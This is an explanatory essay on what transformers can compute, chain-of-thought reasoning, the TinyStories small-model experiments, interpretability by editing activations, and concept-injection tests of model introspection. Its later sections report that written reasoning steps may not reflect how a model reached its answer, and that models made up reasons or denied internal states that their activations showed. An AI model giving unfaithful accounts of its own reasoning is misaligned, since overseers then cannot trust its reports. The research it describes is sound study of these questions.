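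Brubaker's remark that language models "often flub" such sums describes the models of early 2024. Fortnow similarly wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at adding many numbers or multiplying large ones. He quotes this in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) and admits that he did not imagine AI models would find proofs themselves within five years, as they now do. Today's reasoning models write long chains of steps before they answer, without any special prompt. Their success is consistent with the limit on what a model can compute when it answers immediately, because a model makes another pass through its layers for every word it writes.

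### From what is possible to what a model learns

In Brubaker's article, the machine learning researcher Daniel Hsu points out that the limits concern perfect answers in all cases, so a transformer might do well on many inputs to a problem it cannot solve in general. The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the theorems do not give the minimum length for a particular model.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) addressed Hsu's point by studying average accuracy. One of their tasks is a version of the cups problem that uses only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The model has to name the overall rearrangement after n random moves. According to the paper, no TC⁰ circuit can do noticeably better on long inputs than guessing, which is right one time in 60. This stronger statement also depends on an unproved assumption, since it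 can be true only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

Without written steps, small transformers trained on this task could follow about 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Four-layer models that wrote down the result after every move solved all lengths tested, up to 128. Models trained to write down only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing.

In one case in the same experiments, training failed to find a solution that exists. For another set of 60 operations, a shallow circuit can in principle get every answer right by counting, but models without written steps were correct only a quarter of the time at length 128.

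Written steps don't guarantee a correct answer either. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the 60-rearrangement task, described in words as rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. For longer sequences, no model exceeded 7.5%. A much smaller network trained for the task solves it perfectly, so the failure comes from what the Qwen3 models learned rather than a limit on what transformers can compute.

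Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied when a transformer trained on short problems with written solutions will reliably apply the same method to longer ones. They proved that, in an idealised model of training with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking word positions, this is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰. Written steps let a transformer express solutions to harder problems, but under these conditions it is not guaranteed to learn solutions that work at all lengths.

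In the cups example, the model has to find the 500th move to write the 500th place, and during training it may never have had to find anything that far along. Kraus and colleagues solve this by giving every position its own label, a "signpost", which the model can copy into its written steps and match, though the vocabulary then has to grow with the problem. They also have the model record each change as an old value and a new one, so it can work out the current value by counting changes instead of locating the most recent entry. With both techniques, a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine at all lengths, at least in the idealised model, and the written solution is only a constant factor longer than the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

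Their small-scale experiments with ordinary training support the advice. Models with 25 million parameters, trained on rearrangements of five objects, handled sequences up to 1.7 times as long as those in training when they used signposts, and did better when they also recorded changes. Feng and colleagues had earlier found that their models handled longer inputs well without either technique. Both findings can be right, because success on somewhat longer inputs is a much weaker result than a guarantee for all lengths.

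### Whether the model uses what it writes

He and colleagues also proved that the content of the chain matters. If someone replaces it with filler, such as a row of dots, the model has only the original question and a fixed number of passes to work with, so it can be no more accurate than a shallow circuit. For the same reason, no training method can compress the reasoning for such tasks into a fixed number of steps. Many short chains cannot replace a long one either, because running fixed-length chains side by side adds width but no depth, and taking a majority vote among their answers requires only a single layer of threshold gates.

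When the researchers replaced the Qwen3 models' chains with filler, accuracy on the rotation task fell to 3% or less. This does little to test the theorem, because it happened even with four rotations, which a network of fixed depth could easily handle, and also on the tasks where counting is enough.

On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points, while shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. A model can still answer correctly from a shuffled chain by finding the sentence that states the answer, and the results for shortened chains are consistent with this. On one set of competition problems, Qwen3-32B got 33% right when it kept only the first half of its chain, and that half already contained the correct answer for 38% of the problems.

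Written steps can therefore be necessary for a correct answer without accurately explaining how the model reached it. Theorems by He and colleagues do not require the steps to be readable or to reflect the model's actual reasoning, and the researchers cite earlier work in which the steps often left that reasoning out. Li and colleagues also mention that worked examples with incorrect reasoning in the prompt can still improve a model's answers.

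## What small models and opened-up models show about learning

The theorems about transformers don't establish which parameters training will produce. Researchers study that question by experiment, but the largest models are poorly suited to this. In October 2023 Brubaker reported in Quanta Magazine that training a model as large as GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, typically took at least 1,000 specialised processors running for weeks. Only a few companies could do this, let alone train many versions to compare. Some researchers therefore train much smaller models on much less text. Ellie Pavlick, a language model researcher at Brown University, compared this to sequencing a fruit fly's genome instead of a human's.

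### Two million children's stories

Ronen Eldan, a mathematician at Microsoft Research, wanted a data set narrow enough for a small model to master. He first considered mathematics problems, but settled on children's stories after reading one to his five-year-old daughter. Writing a story for a small child still requires grammar, some facts about the world and a memory of who has done what, but the story is short and uses a small vocabulary.

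Even a small language model needs millions of such stories, so Eldan had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write them. Their first attempts were monotonous. By his estimate, about a fifth of GPT-4's stories for four-year-olds were about children going to the park and being scared of the slides. He then had GPT-4 list 1,500 nouns, verbs and adjectives that a four-year-old might know, few enough for him to check himself. For each story, a simple program picked three words at random, added a random requirement such as a plot twist or a happy ending, and prompted one of the two models to write a story that included them all. If any three words can go together, the number of possible combinations is

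(1,500 × 1,499 × 1,498) / 6 ≈ 561 million

The finished data set, called TinyStories, has about 2 million stories, so it covers at most one combination in 280.

Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, used it to train models with 1 million to 30 million parameters and different numbers of layers. Training the largest took no more than a day on four processors. To test each model, they gave it the first halves of 50 stories from outside the training data and had it write the endings. GPT-4 graded every ending for grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning, and they averaged the grades in each category. They chose this over a standard benchmark, whose questions have one right answer and test particular skills, because Eldan wanted to know whether a model could write English at all.

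### What the models learned first

One test story begins with a mean-looking man telling a girl that he will take her cat. A model with a million parameters got stuck in a loop, with the girl repeatedly telling the man she wants to be friends. A model with 28 million parameters produced a coherent but bleak ending in which the man takes the cat and the girl never sees it again. GPT-3.5 has nearly 200 billion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the 28-million-parameter model.

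Every model mastered grammar before consistency. Eldan explained this by what training rewards. The error that training reduces is a sum with one term for each word of the text:

error = −log p(word 1) − log p(word 2) − log p(word 3) − …

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next. Doubling the probability of "to" after "going" lowers the error by exactly as much as doubling the probability of the word most important to the plot. Routine words are far more common, so learning to predict them lowers the total error early in training. A child who wants ice cream has different priorities and can get it by saying just "ice cream".

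The order of learning alone doesn't confirm this explanation. Models might also learn grammar first because it depends mostly on neighbouring words, while consistency can depend on something several sentences back. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving extra weight in training to the words that carry the plot and checking whether models then learn consistency sooner.

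Eldan and Li also saw hints that a network's shape affects what it does well. Networks with fewer layers but more neurons in each were better at questions that required factual knowledge, while those with more layers but fewer neurons in each were better at keeping track of characters and events. A designer with a fixed number of parameters has to choose between the two. Doubling the neurons in every layer roughly quadruples the connections between layers, so the network can have only about a quarter as many layers.

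The theorems on depth don't predict this result, because a short children's story requires few steps that depend on each other. The sample of 50 stories could also hide or mimic a small difference between two models, because the average grade has a statistical uncertainty of about a seventh of the spread between individual grades (1/√50 ≈ 0.14). Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence found the link between shape and ability especially intriguing, but said that researchers would still have to replicate it in larger models.

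### How far the results reach

Eldan and Li gave the same test to GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, and it did far worse. In its ending to the cat story, the man threatens the girl with a court case and then with cremation. But the models differed in training data as well as size, and only the small ones had been trained on this kind of story. Timothy Nguyen, a machine learning researcher at DeepMind, said that a toddler who trains only on toddler tasks might beat an adult at them.

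He and colleagues' rearrangement task fits this remark, since a small specialised network did far better at it than much larger general-purpose models. To measure the effect of size alone, someone would have to train a network as large as GPT-2 on the same two million stories. The small models' fluency also depends on much larger models, which wrote every story used to train them.

GPT-4 both wrote the training stories and graded the models, which is another weakness because it may favour models that it helped to train. Bhagavatula would have liked human grades as well, but doubted that the bias affects comparisons between models trained on similar stories. The bias is therefore less of a concern for the findings about width and depth than for the comparison with GPT-2.

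Eldan, Li and other Microsoft researchers later trained models with about a billion parameters. One learned Python from code written by GPT-3.5 and carefully selected code from the internet, and another learned partly from synthetic "textbooks". In the team's own tests, both compared well with larger models trained on more data. This supports the use of clean synthetic text, but doesn't show that large models learn in the same order as small ones. Pavlick pointed out that mice may be good models of human vision but poor models of human depression. Brubaker's January 2025 article on impossible languages covers another attempt to learn about models by controlling their training text, using invented languages that break the rules of human ones.

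### Changing a network from within

A researcher can also alter a trained model's activations while it runs. In his April 2025 explainer in Quanta Magazine, Brubaker likens one version of this to copying and pasting mental states. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher records one component's activation during the first prompt and inserts it during the second. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component probably carries information about the landmark.

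Researchers have used this method to find where a model stores certain facts. But even when there is strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, they can sometimes change the model's answers about it by altering another part. An edit anywhere between prompt and output can change an answer, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the part that was edited.

Switching off a component can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that it does nothing. Some models contain many separate clusters of components that do the same thing, and if either of two clusters is enough for a task, disabling one has no visible effect. In other cases, the remaining components change their behaviour and take over the work of the disabled part, which Brubaker calls "emergent self-repair". Models may also use different procedures for variations of the same task, so an explanation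 that holds for one wording may fail for another.

The role of individual neurons has become clearer since Brubaker wrote in March 2024 that researchers had rarely identified it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons are understandable, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. But a list of jobs doesn't explain how the neurons work together, and in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Lindsey's team has shifted its focus to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

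### The history of a structure

A neuron with a clear function may still be unnecessary. In Brubaker's September 2025 interview for Quanta Magazine, Naomi Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. Saphra compares such structures to vestigial organs, which developed early and may no longer serve a purpose.

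Saphra sees value in experiments on finished models but considers them insufficient. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron might be responsible for French, or it might interact strongly with many other parts of the model. Observing training can help, because a structure and the ability that depends on it should appear at about the same time. Her team saw this in a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words. One type of internal structure developed, and immediately afterwards the model improved rapidly on difficult points of grammar.

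The timing could still be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause. Saphra therefore also compares training runs that start from different random parameters. If a structure and a behaviour go together across many runs, with everything else held equal, a real link is more likely. Such comparisons are difficult because companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models, and even more rarely release several runs of a large one. Brubaker's January 2026 article covers evidence that models with much greater differences in training, some on images and others on text, seem to converge in how they represent the world.

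As an undergraduate, Saphra tried to prepare networks for messy social media text by starting them on something more structured, and found that an easy task early in training does harm at larger scales. Eldan and Li's tests of their TinyStories models were as simple as the training data, so this problem didn't arise. The models' success therefore doesn't show that a larger model would benefit from starting on children's stories.

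### Whether a model can report its own states

Brubaker's November 2026 article in Quanta Magazine turns to experiments that use altered activations to test introspection, the capacity to be aware of one's own thought processes. Lindsey devised the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The next step was to add this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation:

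new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern

The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the public Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate would produce that result about one time in 20, so the rate is low but not necessarily zero. Some variants trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, as did models that had only learned to predict text.

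Brubaker writes that this "looked a lot like introspection". Lindsey checked one simpler explanation, that the injections just make a model more likely to answer "yes", and found no such effect on unrelated questions. In another experiment, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the same concept into the model's earlier activations, it more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason. So the model's answer depended on its earlier internal state, but its explanation was unreliable.

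In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object that a model could pass Lindsey's main test by detecting that something is unusual, but not that anyone has changed its activations. They added trials in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept, and left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but often labelled these trials as injections too. When "manipulated prompt" was a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. The researchers conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that the models lack it. They could not test the Claude models this way because Anthropic does not give outsiders the necessary access.

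Studies of the mechanism have not settled the matter. According to *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a general shift in a model's outputs can fully explain success on yes-or-no questions. Yet when researchers disturbed one of ten sentences in an early layer, a model with 8 billion parameters could identify the sentence far more often than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a path by which an injection suppresses components that otherwise promote the answer "No". A general bias towards "yes" does not easily explain its findings, though they may not apply outside this artificial setting.

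A model's answers can also fail to reflect what its activations contain. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that denied that concepts had been injected, even though its internal layers carried clear signs of the injections. Accurate information in the prompt about how introspection might work raised the model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. The signal also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would require log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely.

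In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ask which internal representations a model can put into words. They report that a privileged set is available for reports and flexible reasoning, while a much larger share of the model's processing is automatic. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection, including trained habits of denying mental states, which affect how models answer. Shiller thinks a definite verdict isn't possible because outsiders cannot directly examine the most plausible candidates for introspection. He says researchers with access to those models must now show that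 they really are different.
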